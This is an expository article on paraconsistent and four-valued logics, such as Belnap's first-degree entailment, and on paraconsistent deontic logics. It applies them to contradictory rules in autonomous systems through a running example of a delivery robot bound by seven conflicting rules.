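# Four-valued and paraconsistent logics for contradictory rules in autonomous systems

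## What goes wrong when a machine's rules contradict each other?

In classical logic, which most mathematics and software rely on, a contradiction implies every statement. Philosophers and computer scientists developed paraconsistent logics, which block this inference, for theories, databases and bodies of law that contain conflicting information. Four-valued logics, one family of these, allow a statement to be true, false, both or neither. Paraconsistent logics are well suited to rule sets for autonomous systems because a self-driving car, a delivery robot or a software agent may have to obey a traffic code, an operator's manual and a privacy policy at once, and quite possibly nobody has checked those texts against each other.

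The rules here are norms, which state what a system must, may or must not do. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes them from the system's mission. A drone's mission might be to deliver a parcel to an address, while its norms limit how it may get there. Some developers let a machine learn its norms from training data, but that leaves no clear way to work out how the norms interact. If developers instead write the norms in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, they can prove what follows from them. But proofs from flawed rules can reach badly wrong conclusions, as a small example shows.

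### A delivery robot and its seven rules

Imagine a robot that carries parcels along city pavements. Its rules come from a city code, the operator's manual and a privacy annex.

| Rule | Source | Content | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | City code | The robot must move onto the road when an emergency crew orders it to | e → Om |
| R2 | Manual | The robot must never move onto the road | O¬m |
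| R3 | Manual | The robot must keep its parcel compartment locked | Ol |
| R4 | City code | The robot is obliged to record video | Ov |
| R5 | Privacy annex | The robot is not obliged to record video | ¬Ov |
| R6 | City code | The robot may use the cycle path | Pc |
| R7 | Manual | The robot must not use the cycle path | O¬c |

No rule mentions the horn. In the last column, O stands for "it is obligatory that", P for "it is permitted that", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then". The lowercase letters stand for plain statements: e for "an emergency crew orders the robot onto the road", m for "the robot moves onto the road", l for "the compartment is locked", v for "the robot records video" and c for "the robot uses the cycle path".

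R3 is a simple obligation. R2 and R7 are prohibitions, which deontic logicians usually treat as obligations not to do something, so both begin with O¬.

Permission is harder to define. In Gabbay, Horty and colleagues' *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes permissions that someone has granted from permissions that people infer because no prohibition exists. The second kind are weak permissions. For example, the robot may sound its horn because no rule forbids it. R6 is an explicit permission because the city code states it. Hansson also describes an intermediate kind of permission, which follows from a duty. A witness summoned to court by a judge may enter the courthouse, and if the robot must lock its compartment, it may lock it.

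Some legal theorists have doubted that explicit permissions serve any purpose. Alf Ross, whom Hansson discusses, had never heard of a law passed merely to permit a new form of behaviour; a legislator with no reason to interfere says nothing. Hansson agrees that this is usually so, but thinks a legislator might still grant a permission in an unregulated area to establish a principle, such as free expression in a new medium. Explicit permissions are also useful when rules have several authors, because they remain when someone adds a prohibition, whereas weak permissions disappear. The operator therefore still has to address R6 when the manual adds R7. Georg Henrik von Wright, the founder of modern deontic logic, assumed that whatever is explicitly permitted is also weakly permitted. This is true for a single coherent author but not for the cycle path, which one rule permits and another forbids.

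### Conflicts and gaps

Once a fire crew orders the robot off the pavement, R1 requires it to move onto the road and R2 forbids it to. This is an obligation conflict, and the robot will breach one of the two rules whatever it does. Duties can conflict without being exact opposites. Lou Goble, in a chapter for Gabbay and colleagues, gives the example of Ada, who has promised to take her son to the circus on the same afternoon that she has a duty to attend an important committee meeting. She cannot be in both places. Goble also allows for conflicts among three or more duties that are each possible alone but impossible to fulfil together.

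R4 and R5 conflict in a different way. Under R4 the robot has a duty to record video, and under R5 it has no such duty, which is a direct contradiction. The robot can still comply with both rules by recording, since R4 requires it and R5 does not forbid it. But anyone who needs to know whether the robot has a duty to record will find opposite answers in the two documents.

R6 permits what R7 prohibits. Here too the robot has a safe course, since it has no duty to use the cycle path and can stay away, but the permission then becomes worthless. Hansson gives the comparable example of the tension between press freedom and libel law, and notes that either side may prevail, since permissions to speak or to organise often override obligations. The clash is also a logical contradiction if "permitted" in R6 only means "not forbidden", because Pc is then short for ¬O¬c and R6 denies what R7 asserts.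 If an explicit permission is a norm in its own right, the two rules conflict without any formal contradiction.

No rule requires, forbids or expressly permits using the horn, so there is a normative gap. Lawyers often close such gaps with the principle that whatever the law does not forbid is allowed. In criminal law, it appears as the maxim that there is no crime without a law. A designer could give the robot the same principle, or the more cautious one that whatever the rules do not permit is forbidden. In either case, one new rule about horns can overturn the conclusion, whereas in ordinary logical deduction, what follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

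### Why a contradiction implies everything

Direct contradictions do the most obvious damage in classical logic, because any statement follows from them. R4 and R5 together imply, for instance, that the robot is under water.

1. The robot is obliged to record video. (R4)
2. The robot is not obliged to record video. (R5)
3. The robot is obliged to record video, or the robot is under water. (From 1: if a statement is true, so is that statement joined by "or" to anything else.)
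4. The robot is under water. (From 2 and 3: if one of two alternatives holds and it is not the first, it is the second.)

The same four lines would prove any statement put in place of the one about water, including "the robot must unlock its parcel compartment" and its opposite. Logicians call this principle explosion, and a paraconsistent logic is any logic in which it fails.

Each step looks harmless, and people use both patterns daily, so a logician has to give up something that seems right to stop the derivation. In the basic four-valued logic, line 4 no longer follows, because a statement can be both true and false, in which case its denial does not rule it out. Shea-Blymyer mentions paraconsistency as a possible remedy for moral dilemmas in machines, but notes the same drawback, that it gives up commonly accepted principles.

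R1 and R2 do not trigger this argument without some principles about obligation itself. Once the crew has given its order, they yield Om ("the robot must move") and O¬m ("the robot must not move"). Neither is the negation of the other, because the negation of Om is "it is not the case that the robot must move".

### Standard deontic logic

The best-known set of such principles is standard deontic logic (SDL), which logicians built in the decades after von Wright's 1951 paper. Despite the name, Risto Hilpinen and Paul McNamara suspect, in their historical chapter for Gabbay and colleagues, that most researchers reject at least one of its theses on some prominent reading of "ought". Researchers use SDL as a benchmark for other systems.

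Standard deontic logic (SDL) uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could turn out. It assumes that in any given situation at least one of these worlds is ideal. Op ("p is obligatory") is true if p holds in every ideal world, and Pp ("p is permitted") is true if p holds in at least one. Three principles follow from these definitions and this assumption.

Aggregation combines the duties Op and Oq into O(p ∧ q), where ∧ means "and". If the robot keeps its compartment locked in all ideal worlds and stays off the road in all of them, it does both in all of them. By inheritance, if p logically implies q, then Op implies Oq, so a duty to stay locked and off the road implies a duty to stay off the road. Axiom D, Op → ¬O¬p, means that nothing is both required and forbidden. It holds because an ideal world exists, and p cannot be both true and false there.

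Inheritance has had critics for about eight hundred years. Hilpinen and McNamara trace one counterexample to Stephen Langton, who died in 1228. If a man visits his sick father, then necessarily the father is sick, but it hardly follows that the father ought to be sick because the man ought to visit him. Langton put the point in terms of what the man wills. People who build legal reasoning systems still debate the question. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins examine whether a logic for law should close norms under implication.

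### How the road order breaks the logic

Suppose the fire crew gives its order. Then e and R1 give Om, and axiom D turns this into ¬O¬m. This contradicts R2, which is O¬m, so by explosion every formula follows. In the picture of ideal worlds, the robot would have to be both on the road and off it in every ideal world. SDL requires at least one ideal world, but no world can meet that condition.

R1 and R2 are consistent in SDL until an emergency crew turns up, so checking these two rules in the workshop would not reveal the defect. Oddly, these rules about the robot's conduct also imply a factual claim about emergency crews. R2 and axiom D imply that the robot has no duty to move onto the road, and together with R1 this implies that no emergency crew is ordering it there.

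A defender of axiom D could reply with the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that duties such as these are only prima facie duties, each resting on one valid reason that a stronger reason can override. Only one of the robot's two duties would then bind it all things considered, and axiom D would apply to that one. This reply is fair but incomplete, because the robot's memory contains both R1 and R2 as written. A person or program must still reason with both rules before deciding which duty prevails, perhaps by ranking them, and SDL offers no consistent way to represent them together.

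An obvious repair is to delete axiom D. The logician E. J. Lemmon proposed something close to this in 1962, and Goble shows why it is not enough. With the order given, aggregation and inheritance lead to the parcel compartment in five lines:

1. Om. (R1 and the crew's order)
2. O¬m. (R2)
3. O(m ∧ ¬m). (Aggregation, from 1 and 2)
4. m ∧ ¬m logically implies ¬l. (Explosion, since m ∧ ¬m is a contradiction)
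5. O¬l. (Inheritance, from 3 and 4)

A disagreement about the road has produced a duty to leave the compartment unlocked, which contradicts R3, a rule nobody had disputed. The same five lines also produce a duty to sound the horn and a duty to keep it silent. This is called deontic explosion, where a single conflict between obligations makes every act obligatory. The damage is narrower than before, since the five lines prove nothing about whether the robot is under water, but a machine that consults its duties to decide how to act still can't use them to choose.

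*Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance* (Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus, 2012) sorts the known remedies by which of the derivation's three ingredients they weaken. Some logicians restrict aggregation, some restrict inheritance, and some use a paraconsistent logic to block the explosion in line 4. The paper also adopts a set of subtler tests from Goble. A logic may avoid full explosion and still allow one to infer, from a conflict about some act, that every other act is either obligatory or forbidden. In the robot's case, the fire crew's order would then imply that sounding the horn is either obligatory or forbidden, though no rule mentions the horn. The paper rightly counts this as a form of deontic explosion too, since the horn has nothing to do with the road.

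Restricting aggregation or inheritance can handle R1 and R2. Neither restriction helps with R4 and R5, because the argument about the flooded robot used no principle of obligation. Neither helps with R6 and R7 either, if permission just means the absence of prohibition. An engineer might try to remove the contradiction between R4 and R5 by tagging each with its source, so that the city code imposes a duty to record and the privacy annex imposes none. Both tagged statements can be true, but the contradiction returns when someone needs a single answer about whether the robot has a duty to record. A logic for the entire rule set must therefore also deal with explosion in its ordinary, non-deontic form.

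### What a program does instead

Peterson (2020) warns in *How to Act?* that without protection against deontic explosion, artificial agents would be "allowed to do anything" whenever their norms conflict. This is right about what the rules imply, but too strong as a prediction about a working robot, because a program only reaches the conclusions that its procedure searches for.

A simple rule engine starts from the known facts, applies every rule whose condition they meet, and stores the results. It never joins an arbitrary statement to a known one with "or". After the crew's order it would store "must move onto road" and "must not move onto road", which the software may treat as two unrelated labels, and the compartment would stay locked. Programs that prove things by refutation are more likely to draw arbitrary conclusions from a contradiction. To find out whether the robot must unlock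 its compartment, such a program adds "the robot need not unlock it" to the rules and searches for an inconsistency. R4 and R5 give it one to find whatever the question is. Unless the search misses those two rules, the program will answer yes, and it will also answer yes if someone asks whether the compartment must stay locked.

When the simple engine stores both labels, whoever wrote the code has to decide what the robot does. One common choice is to halt. On the pavement, this favours one rule over the other, even though it looks neutral, because a robot that stands still is obeying the manual and ignoring the fire crew.

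The machine can also report an error and leave the decision to a remote operator, provided one is on duty, can see the street and answers before the fire engine needs the space.

Or the program may go down the list and act on the first rule that applies. In the table's order, that is R1, and the robot moves. If a technician loads the manual before the city code, R2 comes first and the robot stays put. Network firewalls apply rules this way by design, and an administrator chooses the order to set priorities. In a rule set assembled from three documents, the order may depend only on the file names. Because the program stops at the first match, its log may not show that a second rule conflicted with the first.

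Replacing the logic does not remove the need for such a choice. Peterson describes a vehicle at a red light whose itinerary leads straight on. A police officer is waving it to the right, but a pedestrian the officer has not seen is stepping into its path. The vehicle should stop. Peterson uses non-classical logics that block deontic explosion, but concedes that these logics still do not determine what to do when obligations conflict, so someone outside the system has to set the priority.

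## How does a logic with four truth values work?

In the 1970s the American logician Nuel Belnap considered a computer that answers questions by drawing inferences from a store of reports. Many people enter these reports, each marking a statement as true or false. Belnap assumed that these people are generally trustworthy but that none is always right. Sooner or later someone will mark as true a statement that someone else has marked as false, which leads to explosion if the machine reasons classically.

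Cleaning the data first may not remove every contradiction because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), no general algorithm detects every logical falsehood. A logic that limits the damage from the remaining contradictions is therefore useful even to a diligent operator.

### Two marks for each statement

Belnap's 1977 solution was to keep both reports. The machine has two marks for each statement, "told true" and "told false". A report that the statement is true adds the first, a report that it is false adds the second, and neither erases the other. This gives four possible states. *The Value of the One Value* (Kapsner and Rivieccio, 2023) describes them purely by what information the computer has received. The delivery robot's rules give examples of three of them. In the table, h stands for "the robot sounds its horn".

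| Statement | Told true by | Told false by | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ol, "the robot must keep its compartment locked" | R3 | no rule | true |
| Ov, "the robot must record video" | R4 | R5 | both |
| Oh, "the robot must sound its horn" | no rule | no rule | neither |

If the operator had loaded the privacy annex without the city code, Ov would have the fourth value, false. A statement has the value true if it has only the told-true mark, and false if it has only the told-false mark. A statement with the told-true mark may therefore have the value true or both.

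Many databases treat any statement they do not contain as false. Under that convention Oh would be false, and the robot's records would be the same whether some document expressly rejected the duty or nobody had thought about it.

The logician J. Michael Dunn had worked out the same structure in his 1966 dissertation. In classical logic, a valuation gives each statement exactly one of two truth values, true and false. Dunn let a valuation relate a statement to one of them, both or neither. His account still has only two truth values, and the four "values" are the sets that can be formed from these two. *Some Useful 16-Valued Logics* (Shramko and Wansing, 2005) writes them as {T}, {F}, {T, F} and the empty set.

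### Calculating with the marks

Belnap's computer also has to work out values for compound statements. It does so with the classical conditions for "not", "and" and "or", but it tracks truth and falsity separately:

- ¬A has the told-true mark if A has the told-false mark, and the told-false mark if A has the told-true mark.
- A ∧ B has the told-true mark if A and B both have it, and the told-false mark if at least one of them has that.
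- A ∨ B has the told-true mark if at least one of A and B has it, and the told-false mark if both have that.

Classical logic uses the same conditions and adds the assumption that every statement has exactly one mark. In an example from Kapsner and Rivieccio, Anne reports rain in Amsterdam and Ben reports rain in Berlin. Neither informant has any view about the other city, yet the computer can conclude that it is raining in both.

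In software, each value takes two bits, one for told-true and one for told-false. Negation swaps them. Conjunction applies ordinary AND to the told-true bits and OR to the told-false bits, and disjunction does the reverse.

Negation therefore exchanges true and false and leaves the values both and neither unchanged. The other two connectives have the following tables, which *40 years of FDE* (Omori and Wansing, 2017) credits to the logician Timothy Smiley.

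| A ∧ B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A true** | true | both | neither | false |
| **A both** | both | both | false | false |
| **A neither** | neither | false | neither | false |
| **A false** | false | false | false | false |

| A ∨ B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A true** | true | true | true | true |
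| **A both** | true | both | true | both |
| **A neither** | true | true | neither | neither |
| **A false** | true | both | neither | false |

Most entries are what one would expect, but joining a statement valued "both" to one valued "neither" with "or" gives a true compound. Take Ov ∨ Oh, "the robot must record video or it must sound its horn". It has the told-true mark because Ov does. It lacks the told-false mark because both parts would need that mark, and no rule denies a duty to sound the horn. The compound therefore counts as plainly true, although the documents contain conflicting rules about recording video and no rule on whether the robot must sound its horn. Kapsner and Rivieccio admit that this is a problem for every logic that uses these tables. They discuss a repair that adds two more values for contested compounds. An easier precaution is to check the values of the simple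 statements before relying on a compound one.

### Truth and information

The four values have two natural orders. In the truth order, *false* is at the bottom, *true* is at the top, and *both* and *neither* lie between them, unranked relative to each other. Conjunction gives the highest value that is at or below each input, and disjunction gives the lowest value that is at or above each input. This explains the strange entries in the tables. The conjunction of *both* and *neither* is *false* because *false* is the only value below them, and their disjunction is *true* because *true* is the only value above them.

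In the information order, *neither* is at the bottom, *both* is at the top, and *true* and *false* are between them. A statement moves up this order when it gains a mark. Negation reverses the truth order but does not change the information order, because ¬A has the same number of marks as A.

The information order has its own versions of "and" and "or", which Omori and Wansing write as ⊗ and ⊕. Applied to two reports, ⊗ keeps only the marks that both contain, and ⊕ keeps every mark that either contains. If Ov is true under the city code and false under the privacy annex, ⊕ yields both and ⊗ yields neither. Mathematicians call a set with two such orders a bilattice. According to Shramko and Wansing, the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg observed that Belnap's four values form the smallest non-trivial bilattice.

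None of the conditions for ¬, ∧ and ∨ depends on a mark being absent, so new reports can add marks to a compound statement but never remove them. If Ol ∧ Ov has the told-true mark today, it will keep that mark after the operator loads a fourth document, though it may also gain a told-false mark.

Pooling loses some information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes a server that receives reports from several of Belnap's computers. One may report a statement as true only, another as false only, a third as both and a fourth as neither. To record which of these verdicts it has received, the server needs a value for every possible set of them, sixteen in all. The robot needs only four values as long as its sources are documents that assert or deny things. If it received ready-made verdicts from other robots, it could still pool the marks, but the result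 would not show whether "both" came from two robots that disagreed or from one that had found a contradiction itself.

### What follows from what

The four values describe statements, but a logic also needs a rule for which arguments are valid. In first-degree entailment, or FDE, an argument is valid if every valuation that gives all the premises the told-true mark also gives it to the conclusion. The conclusion of a valid argument can still have the told-false mark as well, even when only some of the premises have the value both.

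Explosion fails under this definition. Suppose Ov has the value both and w, "the robot is under water", has the value false. Then ¬Ov also has the value both. The premises Ov and ¬Ov both have the told-true mark but w does not, so w does not follow from them.

The same valuation shows which step fails in the four-line argument about the flooded robot. Line 3, Ov ∨ w, has the value both and follows from line 1, but line 4 does not follow from lines 2 and 3. That last step is called disjunctive syllogism. It fails here because line 3 is marked told-true only because Ov is, and Ov keeps that mark even though it is also marked told-false.

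FDE predates Belnap's computer. Omori and Wansing trace it to his unpublished dissertation of the late 1950s and to his work with Alan Ross Anderson on relevance logic, which requires the premises of an argument to have some bearing on its conclusion. "First-degree" means that the logic covers entailments between statements that contain no entailments themselves. Anderson and Belnap could test these entailments without truth values by rewriting the premises as a list of alternatives and the conclusion as a list of requirements, then checking that every alternative shares an item with every requirement.

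Disjunctive syllogism infers B from A ∨ B and ¬A. Together, the premises amount to two alternatives, A ∧ ¬A or B ∧ ¬A. The second alternative contains B but the first does not, so the inference is invalid in FDE. Classical logic accepts the inference because it rules out the first alternative as impossible, but FDE keeps that alternative because a store of reports may contain both A and ¬A.

Kapsner and Rivieccio object to this choice of what to preserve. They imagine a crude satellite navigation system that displays three messages at a junction: straight ahead is wrong, turning left is wrong, and turning left is correct. A sensible driver would not turn left on that basis. They conclude that if a valid argument's premises are true and not also false, its conclusion should also be true and not false. Using this definition with the same truth tables gives what they call exactly true logic.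 It restores disjunctive syllogism, but it also restores explosion, because no valuation makes both a statement and its negation exactly true. They respond to the loss of paraconsistency by saying that wanting a paraconsistent logic is not an argument about what Belnap's values mean.

They are right about the driver, but exactly true logic would not help with R4 and R5, because it derives everything from them. A designer can respect their point more easily by using FDE to draw inferences and having the program check, before it acts, whether the result is only true or both true and false.

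### Laws that survive and laws that fail

Many rules of classical logic still hold. We can infer A from A ∧ B, A ∧ B from A and B, and A ∨ B from A. Double negation holds because swapping the marks twice restores them. De Morgan's laws hold too. The formula ¬(A ∧ B) has the told-true mark exactly when A ∧ B has the told-false mark, which happens when A or B has the told-false mark. The formula ¬A ∨ ¬B has the told-true mark under the same condition. The told-false marks match in the same way. Distribution, which turns A ∧ (B ∨ C) into (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C), holds because the conditions for each mark use "and" and "or" in their everyday sense.

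The following arguments and laws fail. The table uses the material conditional, which treats "if A then B" as short for ¬A ∨ B.

| Argument or law | Values that refute it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disjunctive syllogism: A ∨ B and ¬A, so B | A both, B false | premises both, conclusion false |
| Modus ponens: A and ¬A ∨ B, so B | A both, B false | premises both, conclusion false |
| Transitivity: ¬A ∨ B and ¬B ∨ C, so ¬A ∨ C | A true, B both, C false | premises both, conclusion false |
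| Excluded middle: A ∨ ¬A | A neither | neither |

The three arguments fail because a statement can be both true and false, whereas excluded middle fails because a statement can be neither. If every simple statement has the value neither, so does every compound built from them with ¬, ∧ and ∨. FDE therefore has no logical truths, only valid arguments from premises. Even "if A then A" fails, since as a material conditional it means ¬A ∨ A, which is excluded middle in another order.

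Losing modus ponens affects conditional rules such as R1, e → Om. Suppose the robot's microphone reports an order from a fire crew while its camera software reports that no crew is present. Then e has the value both. R1 is read as ¬e ∨ Om, so ¬e alone can give it its told-true mark, and R1 and e together no longer imply a duty to move. They still do when e has the value true.

Logicians have added better conditionals to FDE. The best known, according to Omori and Wansing, gives "if A then B" the value of B whenever A has the told-true mark, and the value true otherwise. Modus ponens then holds even if e is both, so a disputed report of an order is enough to create the duty. Contraposition, the step from "if A then B" to "if not B then not A", fails for this conditional. If A is true and B is both, the first statement is both and the second is false.

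### Dropping one of the extra values

Two well-known logics each keep three of the four values, with the same truth tables for those values. The Logic of Paradox (LP) omits the value "neither true nor false". Florencio Asenjo first proposed the idea, and Graham Priest developed it from 1979. Strong Kleene logic omits the value "both true and false" instead. *A Survey of Paraconsistent Logics* (Middelburg, 2011) treats the two logics as counterparts that differ in which of these meanings the third value has. Omitting both "neither" and "both" leaves classical logic.

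| Logic | Values | Explosion | Disjunctive syllogism | Excluded middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDE | true, false, both, neither | fails | fails | fails |
| LP | true, false, both | fails | fails | holds |
| Strong Kleene | true, false, neither | holds | holds | fails |
| Classical | true, false | holds | holds | holds |

LP has the same logical truths as classical logic but fewer valid arguments. It can store R4 and R5 together, but it has no "neither" value for Oh, the duty to sound the horn. Whoever loads the rules must therefore mark Oh as true, false or both, even though no document mentions it. Strong Kleene logic can leave Oh undecided but cannot mark both Ov and ¬Ov as told true. Explosion holds there only because no valuation satisfies the premises. A rule set with both direct contradictions and normative gaps, like the robot's, needs all four values to distinguish them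 in its records.

### Switching explosion back on for one statement

Most paraconsistent logicians have no quarrel with classical reasoning where the information is consistent. In Brazil, Newton da Costa began a line of research into logics that can state this condition themselves. Walter Carnielli and João Marcos later generalised it into the logics of formal inconsistency, which have a consistency operator. The formula ∘A states that A behaves classically. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026), in *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*, give three conditions for such an operator in a paraconsistent logic:

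1. A, ¬A and ∘A together imply every statement.
2. A and ∘A do not always imply every statement.
3. ¬A and ∘A do not always imply every statement.

The last two conditions ensure that ∘A leaves open whether A is true or false. Without them, an operator could meet the first condition by making ∘A itself absurd.

In the four-valued version that Omori and Wansing describe, ∘A is true if A is true or false, and false if A is both or neither, so it excludes gaps as well as contradictions. This definition meets the first condition. If ∘A has the told-true mark, A has exactly one mark, so either A or ¬A lacks the told-true mark. No valuation therefore gives that mark to all three premises, ∘A, A and ¬A. Any conclusion follows from them, because no valuation makes the premises hold and the conclusion fail. Disjunctive syllogism is also valid again for A. If ∘A, ¬A and A ∨ B all have the told-true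 mark, A must be false, so the mark on A ∨ B must come from B.

Expressing consistency in FDE requires a new symbol, because no formula built from ¬, ∧ and ∨ can do it. When every simple statement has the value both, every such formula also has the value both, whereas ∘A has to be false. Da Costa used ¬(A ∧ ¬A), "it is not the case that A and not A", to express consistency in one of his own systems, where negation works differently. This fails in FDE because when A has the value both, so do A ∧ ¬A and its negation. The negation therefore has the told-true mark in exactly the case it was supposed to exclude.

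Suppose the operator decides that nobody may dispute the rule about the parcel compartment and adds ∘Ol to the robot's rules. If a later document denies the duty to lock, that denial, R3 and ∘Ol will together imply everything. A program could check for this combination and reject the new document. R4 and R5 still imply nothing about the compartment. If the operator also added ∘Ov, the rules would again imply everything, including that the robot is under water.

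A program can also calculate ∘Ol from the marks instead of taking it as a premise, but it may then have to withdraw the result. Ol is true now, so ∘Ol is true, but one report against Ol would change the value of Ol to both and make ∘Ol false. In this respect ∘ differs from ¬, ∧ and ∨, whose results never lose a mark when new reports arrive.

### Conflicting reports and true contradictions

Priest holds that some contradictions are true, a view called dialetheism. His standard example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then what it states is correct, so it is not true. If it is not true, then what it states is correct, so it is true. Priest accepts both conclusions, and LP lets him do so without accepting every other statement.

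Using LP or FDE does not require accepting dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on paraconsistent logic distinguishes paraconsistency, which concerns which arguments are valid, from dialetheism, which concerns what is true. Belnap called his values "epistemic" and distinguished them from "ontological" truth. Kapsner and Rivieccio report that he never had much sympathy for the idea that a statement could really be both true and false. He used "both" to mean that the computer had been told that a statement was true and also that it was false.

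Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch also think dialetheists claim more than is necessary. They take provisional contradictions as their model case. These arise from causes such as faulty instruments or simple mistakes, and someone may later resolve them, whereas the liar sentence stays contradictory whatever anyone finds out.

An engineer needs only the informational reading, and the same arguments are valid whatever the marks mean. There is no contradiction in reporting that R4 asserts a duty to record and R5 denies it, and anyone can verify this by opening the two documents. If the operator withdraws the privacy annex, Ov changes from "both" to "true", even if nothing outside the rule set has changed.

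A camera can be wrong about whether a fire crew is there, but a city code can create a duty simply by stating it, so there may be no independent fact for R4 or R5 to get wrong. A dialetheist could argue that the robot then really does both have and lack the duty, while a lawyer would more likely expect a court to decide which text prevails. The robot has to operate before this is settled, and the two marks on Ov are enough for it to do so.

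R1 and R2 are harder to represent. After a clear order from the fire crew, Om and O¬m are each marked told-true and not told-false, so FDE gives each the value true. The conflict between the obligations does not give any statement the value "both", because FDE treats Om and O¬m as unrelated statements. To connect them, the logic needs to define what O means when there are four values.

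## How can a logic state that an act is both required and forbidden?

Standard deontic logic (SDL) connects duties with facts through ideal worlds. A four-valued logic can do the same, using Belnap's two marks for every plain statement in each ideal world instead of a single truth value. *Non-contingency in a paraconsistent setting* (2024) notes that FDE already has well-studied extensions with operators of this type. O can be one of these operators.

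### An obligation operator with two marks

The operator needs one condition for each mark:

- Op has the told-true mark if p has the told-true mark in every ideal world.
- Op has the told-false mark if p has the told-false mark in at least one ideal world.

SDL needs only the first condition, because in SDL p is false in any world where it is not true. With four values, a statement can have both marks or neither, so Op can too. The prohibition O¬p has the told-true mark if p has the told-false mark in every ideal world. If "permitted" means "not forbidden", Pp is short for ¬O¬p and has the told-true mark if p has that mark in at least one ideal world.

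After the fire crew's order, the delivery robot's seven rules hold together only if Om, O¬m, Ol, Ov, ¬Ov, Pc and O¬c all have the told-true mark. Two ideal worlds are enough for this:

| Plain statement | First ideal world | Second ideal world | Duty to do it | Duty not to do it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m, "moves onto the road" | both | both | both | both |
| l, "locks the compartment" | true | true | true | false |
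| v, "records video" | both | true | both | false |
| c, "uses the cycle path" | both | false | false | both |
| h, "sounds the horn" | neither | neither | neither | neither |

The last two columns follow from the two conditions. For example, Ov is marked told-true because v is marked told-true in both worlds, and it is marked told-false because v is marked told-false in the first world. The permission Pc is the negation of O¬c, so it also has the value "both". The rules therefore have a model in this logic but not in SDL.

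Deontic explosion fails in this model because O¬l is false even though Om and O¬m both have the told-true mark. The first three lines of the five-line derivation from the road conflict to the parcel compartment still hold. Aggregation holds, so the two duties yield O(m ∧ ¬m). Inheritance also holds for implication in FDE, but line 4 fails because m ∧ ¬m does not imply ¬l in FDE. The model also meets the subtler test that Strasser and colleagues adopted from Goble. The conflict about the road does not imply that the horn is either obligatory or forbidden, because Oh ∨ O¬h has the value neither.

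Ph also has the value "neither", so sounding the horn counts as permitted only if the designer adds the principle that an act is allowed unless a rule forbids it.

### How an obligation conflict becomes a direct contradiction

If the four-valued logic keeps SDL's assumption that every world has at least one ideal world, R2 alone implies that the robot has no duty to move onto the road:

1. O¬m has the told-true mark, so m has the told-false mark in every ideal world.
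2. At least one ideal world exists, so m has the told-false mark in some ideal world.
3. Om therefore has the told-false mark, and ¬Om has the told-true mark.

Om follows from R1 and the crew's order, so the logic now contains both Om and ¬Om. The same reasoning leads from Om to ¬O¬m. Axiom D still holds as a rule of inference, so one conflict between obligations produces two direct contradictions.

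This loses the distinction between denying a duty and forbidding an act, which matters because only a conflict between obligations forces the robot to breach a rule. Coniglio and Peron (2009) point out that conflicting obligations are related to the combination of Op and ¬Op but are not a special case of it. No document denies that the robot has a duty to move, yet the logic derives the denial. A program that reads only the value of Om cannot tell whether some rule denies the duty or forbids the act. It must also check O¬m, which has the value both in the table, whereas O¬v is false.

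Dropping the assumption would block line 2, but it would also allow worlds with no ideal world. In such a world every obligation is marked told-true, because no ideal world provides a counterexample. This is deontic explosion within a single model, and it's hard to see how it would help a rule-writer.

### The first system and its two negations

According to Coniglio and Peron, the first paraconsistent deontic logic was C₁ᴰ, which da Costa and Carnielli published in 1986 to analyse moral dilemmas. They added the axioms of SDL to da Costa's logic C₁, in which a statement and its negation can both be true. Mishra and Sarma (2022), in *Tolerating Inconsistencies*, quote da Costa and Carnielli's opinion that actual moral codes are almost certain to be "not merely deontically inconsistent, but also (logically) inconsistent". Among the robot's rules, R1 and R2 are deontically inconsistent, and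 R4 and R5 are logically inconsistent. Puga and da Costa, in *Sobre una lógica deóntica no clásica*, give a similar motive for their own paraconsistent system, noting that a classical deontic logic excludes real moral dilemmas from the outset and handles even prima facie ones badly.

Negation is less constrained in C₁ than in FDE. If A is false then ¬A is true, but if A is true then ¬A may be true or false. C₁ also has a definable stronger negation, ∼A, which means "not A, and A behaves classically". A and ∼A together imply every statement.

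A prohibition can use either negation, and whether a conflict is tolerable depends on which one it uses. Vaz and Coniglio (2025), in *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFI's*, call O¬p a weak prohibition and O∼p a strong one. C₁ᴰ tolerates Op with O¬p but explodes given Op with O∼p. Their example of a weak conflict is a student who has a class on the night of what may be the last chance to hear a favourite band. Their example of a strong conflict is Sophie, a prisoner in a Nazi camp who must choose which of her two children to save and will lose both if she refuses. They concede that C₁ᴰ cannot represent her dilemma in its strong form, which limits the logic's usefulness.

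An engineer who encodes R2 in C₁ᴰ must therefore make it a weak prohibition. Nothing in the manual's wording, "must never move onto the road", supports that reading, and the only reason to choose it is that the other reading leads to explosion. The same problem arises in any logic that can define a classical negation and apply it inside O.

Direct contradictions cause a worse problem. In Vaz and Coniglio's account of the family of logics that includes C₁ᴰ, an axiom ensures that if p behaves classically, so does Op. R4 and R5 can then both hold only if v itself is contradictory in the actual world, meaning that the robot both is and is not recording video. It is absurd to infer this from a disagreement between a city code and a privacy annex.

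### Deontic logics built on the Logic of Paradox

Middelburg describes a deontic logic based on LP, usually called DLP. It gives Op the value true if p is true in all ideal worlds, false if p is false in at least one, and "both" otherwise. These are the four-valued operator's conditions without the value "neither". DLP therefore tolerates R1 with R2 and R4 with R5. It also requires each world to have an ideal world, so it derives a direct contradiction from every obligation conflict. Like LP, it has no value for a normative gap. Middelburg regards DLP as essentially the same as a logic Coniglio proposed in 2007.

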